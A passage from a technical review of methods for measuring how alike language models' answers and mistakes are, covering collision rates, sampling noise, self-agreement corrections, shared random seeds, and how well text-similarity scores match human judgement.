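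No published study appears to have used human answers this way either, and it is unclear how closely human mistakes resemble those of models. *Evaluation of medium-large Language Models at zero-shot closed book generative question answering* (2023) gave free-text questions to people, who scored 70.1% on average, and reports that their wrong answers were the same as the models' or very similar. However, the models were much weaker than current ones, and the participants were non-native English speakers. The difference between human-written and model-written options in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options* suggests that human and model mistakes are less alike, although inventing a wrong option for a test is not the same as making a mistake.

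Exam records are a more direct source. *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?* (2025) uses 3,202 multiple-choice questions that students answered correctly 60.5% of the time on average. It checks whether a model that answers incorrectly picks the wrong option that students chose most often. For free text, researchers would have to collect human answers to the open questions. With 50 people per question and 60% accuracy, each question would yield about 20 wrong answers, or 190 pairs to compare. A test of 100 questions would require 5,000 human answers. The collision rate would also depend on who took part, since students and specialists make different mistakes.

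For their Dutch word puzzles, van Noord and Voors sorted the mistakes of some models and one person into the same categories, such as repeating part of a clue or fitting only two of the three clues. Both kinds of mistake come from the wording of the puzzle, so people could make them as easily as models. But one person's answers are not enough to estimate a collision rate.

### Comparing the size of numeric errors

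For numeric estimates, a researcher can correlate the direction and size of the models' errors instead of using the collision rate. This captures shared errors that a matcher misses. If the correct answer is 1,000 and two models answer 2,500 and 2,900, a matcher finds no shared mistake, although both models greatly overestimated.

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors on Fermi estimation, which asks for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. With a general trend related to the size of the correct answer removed, the correlation was 0.59 between two different models and 0.91 between two answers from the same model. By the formula for correlated judges, 30 answers from different models at a correlation of 0.59 carry about as much information as 1.65 independent answers. Models from the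 same family were not clearly more alike than others.

Zero correlation is the natural baseline, but misleading questions and mistakes in the answer key can raise the correlation, as they can with graded scores. The paper flagged 5.5% of the recorded answers as possibly wrong. Removing them changed the average error per question by only 5.3%, so these mistakes were probably not the main cause. The method needs answers that can be too high or too low by a measurable amount, which rules out names and most other short answers in words.

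## How does random sampling of answers affect measured agreement?

Random sampling makes measured agreement noisy and usually keeps it below 1, even between two copies of the same model. A language model normally picks each token (a word or part of a word) at random, according to probabilities it calculates. It therefore has a distribution of possible answers to a question, and a single answer is one sample from that distribution.

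The noise from randomly sampling answers can be large. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when comparing two models, sampling answers typically added more noise than the choice of questions. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from sampling answers was typically more than twice the standard error from the choice of questions. Wang studied differences in accuracy, not agreement, but random sampling affects both.

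### Agreement between answer distributions

Suppose a matcher has sorted all possible answers to a question into answer clusters. If the two models give an answer in cluster a with probabilities p(a) and q(a), the probability that one random answer from each model matches is

agreement = sum over clusters of p(a) × q(a)

CAPA's observed agreement is the same sum, taken over answer options instead of clusters. For free text, the probabilities are hard to calculate, so researchers estimate the sum from repeated samples. To estimate CWA, the rate of shared wrong answers, Tieman and Markou pair each of one model's five answers with each of the other model's five, which gives 25 pairs.

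These 25 pairs contain only ten answers, so they carry less information than 25 pairs sampled separately. The table shows the standard error of the estimated agreement on one question when both models have the same two possible answers.

| Probabilities of the two answers | One pair | Five separate pairs | 25 crossed pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.11 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.16 |

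Crossing halves the error in the first row without sampling more answers. It helps little in the second row because a single unusual answer affects five pairs. Averaging over 100 such questions divides all these errors by ten.

Comparing each model's most common answer would remove much of the noise, but it doesn't measure how often single answers match. If two models split 60–40 and 40–60 between the same two answers, their most common answers differ, but their randomly sampled answers match 48% of the time. Comparing the most common answers is right if people will take a majority vote over many samples. If each model will answer only once, the crossed pairs are more informative.

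### Identical models can score zero

If two copies of a model both give one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, they agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time. Suppose every question has two options and the answer with probability 0.6 is always correct. Both copies then assign an average probability of 0.6 to the correct option, so CAPA's chance baseline is 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52. Observed agreement equals this baseline, so CAPA is 0.

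The copies score higher if some questions are harder for them than others. Suppose they always answer half the questions correctly and have a 20% chance of answering each of the others correctly. Their average accuracy is still 0.6 and the baseline is still 0.52, but they agree on 84% of questions, which gives a CAPA of 0.67. With two options, CAPA is above zero only if the two models tend to put more probability on the correct answer for the same questions.

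Goel and colleagues prove that CAPA stays below 1 whenever the models are less than certain, and they consider this an advantage. It lets the measure distinguish two models that are both almost certain of an answer from two that both give it a probability of 0.8. A score of 0 for identical copies is also reasonable if it is used to judge a panel of voters. In the first example, knowing that one copy got a question wrong doesn't help predict whether the other will, so their votes are independent. But 0 is clearly wrong as a measure of how alike the two models are.

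### Dividing by self-agreement

One remedy compares the agreement between two models with how often each agrees with itself. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about sums of products,

sum of p(a) × q(a) ≤ √(sum of p(a)² × sum of q(a)²)

The sum of p(a)² is the probability that two independent answers from the first model match, which is its self-agreement. The right-hand side is therefore the geometric mean of the two self-agreements, and it sets a ceiling on the agreement between the models. Dividing by it gives

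corrected similarity = agreement / √(self-agreement₁ × self-agreement₂)

The result is 1 only if the two models have the same distribution of answers, and 0 if they never give the same answer. The inequality still holds after averaging agreement and self-agreement over many questions. Population geneticists use the same ratio, called Nei's genetic identity, to compare the frequencies of gene variants in two populations, as in *A Study on the Clustering of Extra Virgin Olive Oils*.

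The table compares a model that splits its answers 60–40 with four others.

| Second model's probabilities | Agreement | Ceiling | Corrected similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.4 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.00 |
| 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.94 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.83 |

A model that samples its answers at random can agree more often with a model that always gives the first model's most likely answer than with a copy of itself. Raw agreement tends to be higher with a model that answers consistently, so it can rank a different model as more similar than an identical one.

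In practice, two different models can agree with each other more than two runs of a third model do. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) had 18 models pick the most important fifth of the sentences in web documents. They measured how much two selections overlapped beyond what sentence position and length would explain. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.203 with each other, twice the 0.101 for two runs of GPT-4o. Two runs of GPT-5.4 scored 0.272, so its agreement with Claude was about three quarters of its agreement with itself.

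Nakayashiki and Watanabe had expected GPT-5.4's self-agreement to exceed the agreement between any two different models. One of the 153 pairs, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash, had slightly higher agreement, at 0.289, although the difference was within the margin of error. This is possible because GPT-5.4's consistency doesn't limit how well two other models can agree.

### Estimating self-agreement

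Self-agreement must come from distinct pairs of samples. Crossing five answers with themselves gives 25 pairs, but five of those pair an answer with itself and always match. For the model with a 60–40 split, including them raises the expected self-agreement from 0.52 to 0.52 + 0.48 / 5 = 0.616. Two identical models would then have a corrected similarity of only 0.52 / 0.616 = 0.84. If a model gives an answer in cluster a on c(a) of n samples, the unbiased estimate is

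self-agreement = sum over clusters of c(a)(c(a) − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Tieman and Markou's collision rate removes such self-matches in the same way.

Even when the estimates of agreement and self-agreement are unbiased, their ratio can be badly wrong on a single question. Suppose two models each give answer A three times and answer B twice. Of the 25 pairs that take one answer from each model, 13 match, so agreement is 0.52. Within each model, only 4 of the 10 pairs match, so self-agreement is 0.40 and the corrected similarity is 0.52 / 0.40 = 1.3. Researchers should therefore average agreement and self-agreement over all questions before dividing.

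The ratio is least reliable when self-agreement is low. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, studied the equivalent correction for correlations, which divides by the geometric mean of two reliabilities. A reliability is the share of a measurement's variation that would reappear if the measurement were repeated. They applied the correction to two scores for how difficult images are to classify, and got impossible correlations, above 1 in magnitude, in 70 of 100 image classes. The largest was about 24,000, because some estimated reliabilities were close to zero. They also prove that the expected squared error can be infinite even when the correlation and the reliabilities come from separate training runs. They therefore apply the correction only if both reliabilities are clearly above zero, and then divide using the upper ends of their confidence intervals.

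Self-agreement is unlikely to be that low on questions with short factual answers, but it could be on open questions where almost every sample falls in a new cluster. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026), which compares the internal representations of small language models, always reports the corrected value next to the raw one. Always reporting both is sensible for free-text answers too.

### What the ratio loses

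Dividing by self-agreement removes information about how often two models agree. Two models that both spread their answers evenly over the same 50 clusters have a corrected similarity of 1, yet they agree only 2% of the time. Someone who wants to know how often one model would repeat another's mistake needs the raw agreement rate.

The ratio also has no chance baseline. Two fully consistent models with 90% accuracy and independent errors agree on the right answer 81% of the time, so their corrected similarity is at least 0.81. Replacing the 1 in the kappa form with the ceiling would correct for both problems:

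(agreement − chance baseline) / (ceiling − chance baseline)

For the identical copies that agreed on 84% of questions, this gives 0.32 / 0.32 = 1. For the copies with a 60–40 split on every question, it gives 0 / 0, which is undefined. The ceiling there is no higher than chance, so agreement cannot show whether the models are alike.

An imperfect matcher adds a further bias if it misses fewer true matches between answers from the same model than between answers from two models with different styles. The ceiling will then be too high relative to the agreement, and the corrected similarity will be too low.

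### Shared seeds, prompts and letters

Test conditions can also make answers agree. Ali looked for groups of multiple-choice questions that models tended to get right or wrong together, which could indicate that the questions depend on the same missing knowledge. A single model's knowledge doesn't change between runs, so it can't be why the model gets two questions both right in some runs and both wrong in others. Ali found such groups in all three tests where the questions in a run shared a random seed or a set of solved examples, but in none of the 12 tests where every answer used its own seed.

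A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. The sampler draws one random number for each possible token, divides the token's probability by that number, and chooses the token with the largest result. If all questions share a seed, a low number for the token "B" makes "B" more likely on every question whose answer comes at that step. Questions whose correct answer is B are then answered correctly in the same runs, as if they tested the same knowledge. In Qwen2.5-7B's shared-seed test, the shares of A, B, C and D varied 11.8 times as much between runs as they would have if the answers were unrelated. The number of correct answers per run did not reveal the problem, because gains on some questions cancelled losses on others.

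Sharing solved examples had a similar effect on Llama-3-8B, which tended to copy the letters of the example answers. Qwen2.5-7B did not copy them, but its runs still agreed more when they shared an example. A model can also favor certain letters without a shared seed or prompt. Llama-3.2-1B, which produced most of the letter pattern across Ali's 24 models, answered A in 81% of its replies. When Ali moved the options to different letters, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions.

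These effects differ in how far they apply to free text:

| Test condition | Effect on free-text comparisons |
|---|---|
| Same seed for two models | Can raise their agreement on the same question |
| Same seed for all questions | Probably weaker, because answers rarely share the same tokens at the same step |
| Same solved examples | Can still influence content, wording and level of detail |
| Letter preference | Absent without lettered options, but models can have other default answers |

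Sharing a random seed between models matters most when measuring how similar they are. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) did this deliberately in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* to compare accuracies with up to 75% fewer samples. A shared seed changes which answers occur together but not how often each model gives each answer. If a model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and another with probability 0.4, two copies of it agree 52% of the time when sampled independently and always agree when they share a seed. If a second model gives the same two answers with probabilities 0.8 and 0.2, and the answers are single tokens, sharing a seed would raise its agreement with the first model from 0.56 to 0.80.

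The method assumes that the models divide text into the same tokens, so the effect is harder to predict for models from different developers. Giving every answer its own seed is safest. If two models have already answered with the same five seeds, a researcher can drop the five pairs of answers that share a seed and keep the other 20.

The effect of a shared prompt is harder to remove, because both models have to answer the same question. Researchers can vary the instructions and compare answers that came from different wordings. In Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study, rewording lowered GPT-5.4's self-agreement only from 0.272 to 0.248. Adding solved examples can have a much larger effect. Li and Ni found that, without examples, Qwen2-1.5B was 3.8 percentage points less accurate than Llama-3.2-3B on a set of science questions, but with two examples it was 16.6 points more accurate. A change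 that large also changes which questions the models get wrong, so a similarity score measured with one prompt may not hold for another.

Length limits can create shared errors as well. In Ali's tests on math word problems, a limit of 256 tokens left 55% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers incomplete, and its accuracy was 51.0%. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, its accuracy was 90.3%. Two models with the same tight limit would probably both fail on questions that need long solutions, regardless of their ability.

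### Uncertainty when pairs share a model

For a single pair of models, a researcher can estimate uncertainty by resampling the questions, which means repeatedly drawing as many questions as the original set has, at random with replacement, and recalculating the score each time. All the answers to a question stay together. The middle 95% of the scores form a 95% interval. Klein and colleagues recommend this method for error consistency, but warn that the resampled scores tend to be too low when there are few questions and the models are very accurate, because some resamples contain no errors by one of the models, which sets error consistency to 0.

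Studies of many models need a different method, because pairs that share a model are not independent. Tieman and Markou's 38 models form 38 × 37 / 2 = 703 pairs, and each model belongs to 37 of them. If one model has unusual answers, all 37 scores shift together. Tieman and Markou describe each pair's score as an overall average, plus an effect for each of the two models, plus a remainder specific to the pair. If the model effects have variance V_model and the remainders V_pair, then for M models

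variance of the average score = 4V_model / M + V_pair / (M(M − 1) / 2)

Suppose both variances are 1. With 38 models, the variance of the average is 4/38 + 1/703 = 0.107. Treating the 703 pairs as independent would give 3/703 = 0.004, and a standard error only a fifth as large as it should be. These values are realistic, since the models then account for two thirds of the variance between pairs, within the range of 61–85% that Tieman and Markou found for their corrected CWA scores after converting them to ranks. The first term shrinks only with more models, not with more questions or samples per model.

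Tieman and Markou therefore resample models instead of pairs:

1. They draw 38 models at random with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. They form all pairs of the drawn models, leaving out any that match a model with itself.
3. They recalculate the result from those pairs.
4. They repeat this 2,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

In 300 simulations with no real effect, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero 3% of the time, compared with the expected rate of about 5%, so the method is slightly cautious in this setting.

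The intervals include uncertainty from the choice of models, but not from the questions, the prompts or the particular answers sampled. Nakayashiki and Watanabe instead resampled their documents, grouped by website, so their intervals don't show how much the results depend on the 18 models they chose.

Resampling by model also treats closely related models as separate draws. Tieman and Markou's 38 models include two configurations of GPT-5.6 Terra, which probably provide less information than two unrelated models would. Resampling whole model families would account for this, but with few families the intervals would be wide and unreliable.

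## How well do similarity scores for longer responses match human judgement?

Similarity scores for longer responses match human judgement only moderately, and the agreement depends heavily on the task. Essays, advice, explanations and stories make many points, so researchers cannot simply check whether two models gave the same answer. Instead, they score how similar the two texts are. Even a score that matched human judgement perfectly would not measure shared mistakes, because two texts can be very similar when only one of them is wrong.

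### What each kind of score measures

| Instrument | What it compares | What affects the score |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Words and phrases that both texts contain | Falls when two texts make the same point in different words |
| Embedding similarity | One vector for each whole response | Rises with a shared topic or style, and barely reacts to small changes of fact |
| Matching of sentences or points | Each part of one response with the closest part of the other | Depends on how the method divides the texts and scores each pair of parts |
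| Rating by a language model | Whatever the prompt specifies | Depends on the prompt, the rating format and the model |

BLEU, the best-known measure of word overlap, comes from machine translation research. It counts how many sequences of one to four words from one text also occur in the other. The result depends on which text comes first, so researchers comparing two models average the scores from both orders.

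Embedding similarity is the cosine between the vectors that an embedding model assigns to the two responses. Answers to the same question share a topic, which already makes their vectors similar. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared it with a more detailed score, InfoMatch, which works sentence by sentence:

1. A program splits both responses into sentences and calculates an embedding for each sentence.
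2. For every sentence in response A, it finds the most similar sentence anywhere in response B. The average of these similarities is P.
3. It repeats this from B to A, which gives R.
4. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, 2PR / (P + R).

Suppose A has two sentences, which match two of B's four sentences with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8. P is the average of these, 0.85. B's other two sentences have no close match in A, with similarities of only 0.4 and 0.3, so R is (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.60. The score is 0.70, and R is low because B contains material missing from A.

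InfoMatch lets several sentences match the same sentence, so a response can get credit more than once for the same point. *SEFORA* (Peyghambari Oskoui, Almousa and colleagues, 2026) avoids this with UniMatch, which compares a model's comments on student essays with a teacher's. A language model first splits the comments into units that each address one aspect of the writing, since a single sentence can contain both praise and criticism. Another model rates pairs of units from 0, for irrelevant or contradictory, to 4, for nearly equivalent. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one matching with the highest total rating.

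To choose a way of rating the units, Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues had two graduate students rate 120 pairs. Word-overlap measures had a correlation below 0.1 with the students' average ratings. Embedding methods reached at most about 0.67, and the best language model reached 0.81. The two students' ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with each other, but this doesn't mean that the model outperformed a person, because the model was compared with the students' average, which is less noisy than either student's ratings alone. Word overlap probably did badly because the units are short comments, which can make the same point without sharing a phrase.

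### Human ratings of 90 response pairs

Qiu and colleagues tested 25 similarity measures on whole responses. They took 90 pairs of responses from the dataset behind the Artificial Hivemind study, which had concluded from embeddings that different models give very similar answers. The pairs covered a broad range of embedding similarities, and the researchers edited some to vary features such as headings and lists. Three people rated the overall similarity of each pair from 1 to 5. A day later, they rated similarity of meaning and similarity of form separately.

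The table shows the rank correlation between four of the measures and the average human ratings.

| Measure | Overall (95% interval) | Meaning | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.40 (0.21–0.56) | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| InfoMatch | 0.59 (0.45–0.71) | 0.61 | 0.26 |
| BLEU | 0.61 (0.46–0.72) | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Punctuation profile | 0.55 (0.39–0.67) | 0.49 | 0.31 |

All the intervals for overall similarity exclude zero, so each measure tracks human ratings to some extent. InfoMatch and BLEU are practically tied. Both have higher estimates than embedding similarity, but their intervals overlap with the one for embedding similarity, which doesn't establish either that they are better or that all three are equally good. All the measures scored the same 90 pairs, and an unusual pair can shift several correlations together, so the difference between two correlations may be more certain than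 their separate intervals suggest. A direct test would resample the 90 pairs many times and calculate an interval for that difference.

Part of the gap could also come from how the researchers prepared the texts. They calculated embedding similarity from the raw responses, but removed formatting and code blocks before calculating BLEU and InfoMatch.

The punctuation profile compares the relative frequencies of punctuation marks in the two responses. It had a higher estimated correlation with ratings of meaning than embedding similarity did, although punctuation carries very little information about content. Responses that make similar points probably also tend to use similar kinds of sentences and lists. A score can therefore correlate with human ratings in one sample without measuring what people were rating.

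The raters disagreed with each other, which limits how well any measure can correlate with their ratings. Two raters' overall ratings of the same pairs had an average correlation of 0.47. By the standard formula for averaging raters, the mean of three such ratings has a reliability of 3 × 0.47 / (1 + 2 × 0.47) = 0.73. A perfect measure would therefore have a correlation of about √0.73 = 0.85 with the mean rating. BLEU and InfoMatch are closer to this limit than to 1, but still well below it.

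### Similar meaning in different words

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models (153 pairs) on 279 open-ended questions, with each model answering every question at least 30 times. The researchers rescaled every measure so that 1 means two models' responses are as similar as two responses from the same model, and 0 means they are only as similar as randomly paired responses from the whole collection.

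| Measure | Similarity between models |
|---|---|
| Embedding similarity | 0.91 |
| InfoMatch | 0.81 |
| BLEU | 0.34 |
| Use of stock opening phrases | 0.12 |

Qiu and colleagues conclude that the models express similar meanings in different words. BLEU measures wording directly, so the evidence for different wording is strong. The evidence for shared meaning is weaker because it comes from embeddings of whole responses and of sentences, which cannot establish that two models made the same claims.

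The measures even show opposite trends in how similar models are. Among 15 models from five families, the average distance between models' whole-response embeddings fell by 10.0% from 2024 to 2026, while the InfoMatch distance, which compares sentences, rose by 9.6%. Both measures used the same embedding model.

### Experts pick the odd one out

Rating similarity on a scale is difficult, and people may use the same scale differently. *IDEAlign* (Nam, Langlois and colleagues, 2026) gave experts a simpler task. Each expert read three comments on the same material and picked the one whose content differed most from the other two. The instructions specified which differences mattered, such as the change a student was asked to make, and told the experts to ignore style.

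The researchers used two educational datasets. In one, 11 mathematics teachers and two language models commented on what students understood in four lesson transcripts, and ten other educators made 640 odd-one-out choices. In the other, 32 English teachers and four models gave feedback on 18 student essays, and seven experts made 458 choices.

The choices yield a similarity score for any two comments, A and B:

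similarity = triplets with A and B where the expert picked the third comment / all triplets with A and B

An earlier version of the paper, *IDEAlign* (2025), compared the resulting rankings of pairs with rankings from automatic measures. The table shows some of the rank correlations.

| Method | Essay feedback | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Sentence-BERT embeddings | 0.20 | 0.01 |
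| MiniLM-L6 embeddings | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| BERTopic, which compares topics | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4.1 picking the odd one out | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Experts' choices, resampled | 0.91 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1 was closest to the experts on both tasks. In the earlier version, model judges improved on word overlap, embeddings and topic models by 9–30%. The published version reports an improvement of 11–18%, but it uses a different measure, the distance between each method's predicted choices and the experts' actual ones.

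The way that measure turns similarities into predicted choices puts embeddings at a disadvantage. Suppose the three pairs of comments in a triplet have cosines of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80. The comment that appears in the two least similar pairs should be the odd one out. The conversion gives it a probability of 1 − (0.85 + 0.80) / 2.55 = 35%, and gives the others 33% and 31%. The embedding model therefore scores almost the same as guessing, even though it ranked the pairs clearly. The rank correlations do not have this problem, but embeddings still do badly on them for mathematical reasoning, where none of the 16 models exceeded 0.2.

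On essay feedback, some embeddings match experts' choices better after processing that removes part of the variation in their vectors. The best of these had a distance of 0.415 from the experts' choices, compared with 0.449 for BLEU. GPT-4.1, used as a judge, had a distance of 0.374, about 10% lower than the best embedding method.

The remaining gap to the experts is large on essay feedback and smaller on mathematical reasoning. The expert figures come from rankings resampled from the same set of choices, so those rankings have many choices in common. Two separate groups of experts would probably agree less, which would narrow the gap. Nam and colleagues recommend using model judges to reduce human review, not to replace it.

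Model judges also agreed more closely with the experts when asked to pick the odd one out than when asked for a similarity score. On mathematical reasoning, GPT-4.1's correlation with the experts was 0.68 when it picked the odd one out and 0.56 when it scored similarity. Part of this advantage may come from the fact that the experts also picked the odd one out.

A small experiment suggests one reason why embedding scores differ from human judgements. Nam and colleagues rewrote the two comments on mathematical reasoning with the lowest average similarity in a more formal style, without changing their content. The comments' similarity rose by 17–82% with five embedding models and by 5% with GPT-4.1, but fell by 2% with Claude Sonnet 4. The experiment used only one pair of texts, but it shows that a shared style can raise embedding similarity even when the content stays the same.

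BLEU's results vary the most. Its correlation with human ratings was 0.61 for whole responses, but word-overlap measures were almost useless for short feedback units. *BenGER* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.70 between BLEU and human grades on 45 solutions to German legal problems, compared with 0.32 for sentence embeddings. BLEU measured each solution's overlap with a reference solution, and the graders used a rubric based on that same reference. Word overlap is probably more informative in legal writing because lawyers often have to use exact terms. Researchers therefore need to validate a similarity score on the kind of text they are studying.

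### Why similar text is not shared error

A similarity score compares everything in two responses, and most of that content may be correct. Suppose three models answer the question "How do I put out a pan of burning oil?"

- **Model A:** Turn off the heat, cover the pan with a metal lid and leave it to cool. Pouring water on burning oil is dangerous.
- **Model B:** Turn off the heat, cover the pan with a metal lid and leave it to cool. Pouring water on burning oil is not dangerous.
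- **Model C:** Tap water is a safe way to deal with hot fat that has caught light.

A and B differ by a single word, but only B is wrong. B and C share only five words ("water", "is", "a", "to" and "with"), yet they make the same dangerous mistake. Word overlap would rank A and B as far more similar than B and C, even though B and C are the pair that share an error.

Embeddings can fail in the same way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about research grants, one saying that funding "may" be available and the other that it "may very well" be. Their cosine similarity is 0.96, and negating one of them raises it to 0.98. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) attributes this weakness to how embedding models learn the meaning of words from the surrounding text, because a statement and its negation occur in much the same contexts.

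*Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) tested this on a larger scale. For each of 8,327 passages, a language model wrote a near-copy with one fact changed, such as beryllium instead of magnesium, and a rewrite that kept all the facts. An embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity of 0.992 to the originals, and the faithful rewrites 0.827. It scored the altered copy higher than the faithful rewrite in 99.6% of cases.

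The rewrites in Adeola's dataset were on average about five times as long as the originals, which explains part of the difference. But even in the quarter of cases where the rewrites expanded least, the altered copies scored an average of 0.12 higher than the rewrites. Training the embedding model on such examples helped, but the altered copy still ranked first about 70% of the time.

Embeddings do respond to some contradictions. On ordinary pairs of sentences, the untrained model gave an average similarity of 0.52 when one sentence followed from the other and 0.30 when they contradicted each other. The contradictory pairs usually differ in more than one word, though. Embeddings are worst at detecting contradictions when two long texts are almost identical, and a factual mistake can easily be the only small difference between them.

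Human similarity ratings do not measure whether two responses share an error, because Qiu and colleagues told their raters to ignore which response was better or more correct. In one pair, both responses explain a linear graph, a set of points joined in a single line. One response correctly says that each endpoint has one connection. The other says that every point has two, which would make the line a closed loop. The pair has an embedding similarity of 0.85 and an average human rating of 3 out of 5 for similarity in meaning. A reader could not tell from either number that only one response contains the error.

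### Comparing sets of false claims

To measure shared errors in longer responses, a researcher can compare the false claims that they contain:

1. A language model splits each response into separate claims.
2. A person or a model checks each claim against reliable sources.
3. A matcher finds the false claims that both responses make.
4. The researcher divides the number of shared false claims by the number of different false claims in the two responses combined.

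The last step gives the Jaccard overlap of the two sets. In the burning-oil example, the overlap is 0 for models A and B and 1 for models B and C.

For short answers, this calculation gives a result close to CWA. In the 100-question example, each model gives 40 wrong answers, 10 of which match the other model's. The two sets contain 40 + 40 − 10 = 70 different mistakes, so the overlap is 10/70 = 0.14. CWA is slightly higher, at 10/60 = 0.17, because it counts a question once even if the models give two different wrong answers.

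*TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (2025) includes a GPT-4o prompt for the first step, splitting an answer into short statements that are each clear without the question or the other statements. For the last step, *When LLMs Invent Rust Crates* (2026) uses Jaccard overlap to compare the sets of nonexistent code components that different models invent. These components have names, so they are easier to match than false statements in ordinary language.

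Counting claims also captures more than marking whole responses as right or wrong. *Not Wrong, But Untrue* (2025) examined 40 responses to questions about a collection of documents and found unsupported statements in 12. The faulty responses averaged 1.5 such statements for ChatGPT, 3 for NotebookLM and 4 for Gemini. These averages come from only two to six responses per tool, but they show why two models can both give faulty responses and share only some of their mistakes, or none.

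Checking the claims takes the most work. If 18 models each answer 279 questions once, and each response contains 20 claims, someone has to check about 100,000 claims. With 30 responses per question, as in the study by Qiu and colleagues, the number rises to about three million. Matching takes less work because it involves only the false claims. Peyghambari Oskoui and colleagues had to compare all feedback units, and they reduced the work by having a model rate 50 pairs at a time.

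Mistakes in checking claims can seriously distort the measured overlap in errors. A model used as a checker can miss shared errors that it would make itself, as can a judge without a reference answer. Wrongly rejecting true claims inflates the overlap instead. Suppose two models each make 100 claims, five of which are false, and they share one of those false claims. They make nine distinct false claims between them, so the correct overlap is 1/9, or about 0.11. If they also share 60 true claims and the checker rejects 5% of all true claims, each model appears to make 4.75 extra false claims on average, three of which they share. The overlap then rises to about 4/15.5, or 0.26.

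The result also depends on how the first step divides the text into claims. "The treaty was signed in Rome in 1950" could count as one false claim, or as a true claim about the place and a false one about the date. The claims from both models' responses therefore need the same level of detail, as answer clusters do.

Response length also affects similarity scores. A model that writes more has more opportunities to make mistakes, and a large difference in the number of mistakes limits how much two models' mistakes can overlap, as it does for CWA. If one model makes a false claim that the other doesn't mention, the omission could mean that the second model would get the fact right, or only that it didn't cover the subject. A researcher can ask the second model about the claim directly, but its answer may differ from what it would have written without that question.

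Checking only for false claims misses some errors, such as an essay drawing a bad conclusion from true statements or advice leaving out an essential warning. Finding these errors requires a list of criteria, as checking translations and summaries does. Two models can also write nearly the same story without sharing any error.

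## What should the similarity of longer responses be compared with?

Ideally, researchers would compare the similarity of two models' longer responses with the similarity of independent writers' responses to the same prompt. Nobody has reliably measured the writers' similarity for the prompts in the best-known study, so researchers have used substitutes that are easier to collect, such as responses to different prompts. The same similarity score can make two models' responses look nearly identical or only moderately alike, depending on the substitute.

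### Krippendorff's alpha

Researchers who ask several people to translate or annotate the same material face a similar problem, and many use a measure of agreement called Krippendorff's alpha. Its general form needs only a way to calculate the distance between two annotations:

alpha = 1 − observed distance / expected distance

The observed distance is the average distance between annotations of the same item, such as two people's translations of one sentence. The expected distance is the average distance between annotations of different items, such as translations of two unrelated sentences. Alpha is 1 if everyone gives the same annotation for each item, and 0 if annotations of one item are no closer to each other than to annotations of other items.

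If distance is 1 minus similarity, the formula becomes

alpha = (observed similarity − expected similarity) / (1 − expected similarity)

which is the kappa form with similarity in place of agreement. To compare two models, a researcher would take the observed similarity from their responses to the same prompt and the expected similarity from their responses to different prompts. This requires no answer key, no clusters and no list of options.

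*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) had already used the same correction to make a similarity score easier to read. BERTScore matches each word or part of a word in one sentence with the closest one in the other, and its raw scores fall in a narrow range. The researchers averaged the scores of a million random pairs of sentences from the web to get a baseline b, then replaced every score with (score − b) / (1 − b). If b were 0.85, for example, a raw score of 0.90 would become 0.33. The correction cannot change which pairs rank as most similar, because it applies the same baseline to all of them.

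### Why alpha is hard to interpret for free text

*Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks* (Braylan, Alonso and Lease, 2022) calculated alpha for seven kinds of annotation with very large numbers of possible answers. One dataset contained about ten English translations of each of 250 Japanese sentences. The table shows the results for four ways of measuring distance, together with two alternatives to alpha that the paper proposes.

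| Distance measure | Alpha | Sigma | KS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of word edits | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| BLEU | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.85 |
| GLEU, a version of BLEU for single sentences | 0.17 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| BERTScore | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.91 |

Alpha ranges from 0.17 to 0.45 for the same translations depending on the distance measure, so a value means little unless the measure is also given. All four values are well below 0.667, which Krippendorff gave as the lowest conceivable limit for acceptable agreement. Good translations of a sentence can use quite different words, which keeps the observed distance well above zero, so a low alpha doesn't mean the translators did badly. In one example with three sentences, translations of the same sentence were clearly closer to each other than to translations of the other sentences, yet alpha was only 0.35.

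Alpha also discards information because it compares only two averages. An average observed distance of 0.6 and an average expected distance of 0.9 always give an alpha of 0.33, however much the individual distances vary. If they vary little, any two translations of the same sentence are closer than any two translations of different sentences, but if they vary a lot, many translations of the same sentence are no closer than unrelated ones. Braylan and colleagues illustrate this with two hypothetical datasets that both have an alpha of 0.33. Their first alternative to alpha, sigma, is 0.98 for one and 0.26 for the other.

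Sigma is the share of observed distances that would be unusually small for unrelated annotations:

1. The researcher collects the distances between annotations of different items.
2. They find the distance that only 5% of these fall below.
3. They calculate what share of the distances between annotations of the same item fall below it.

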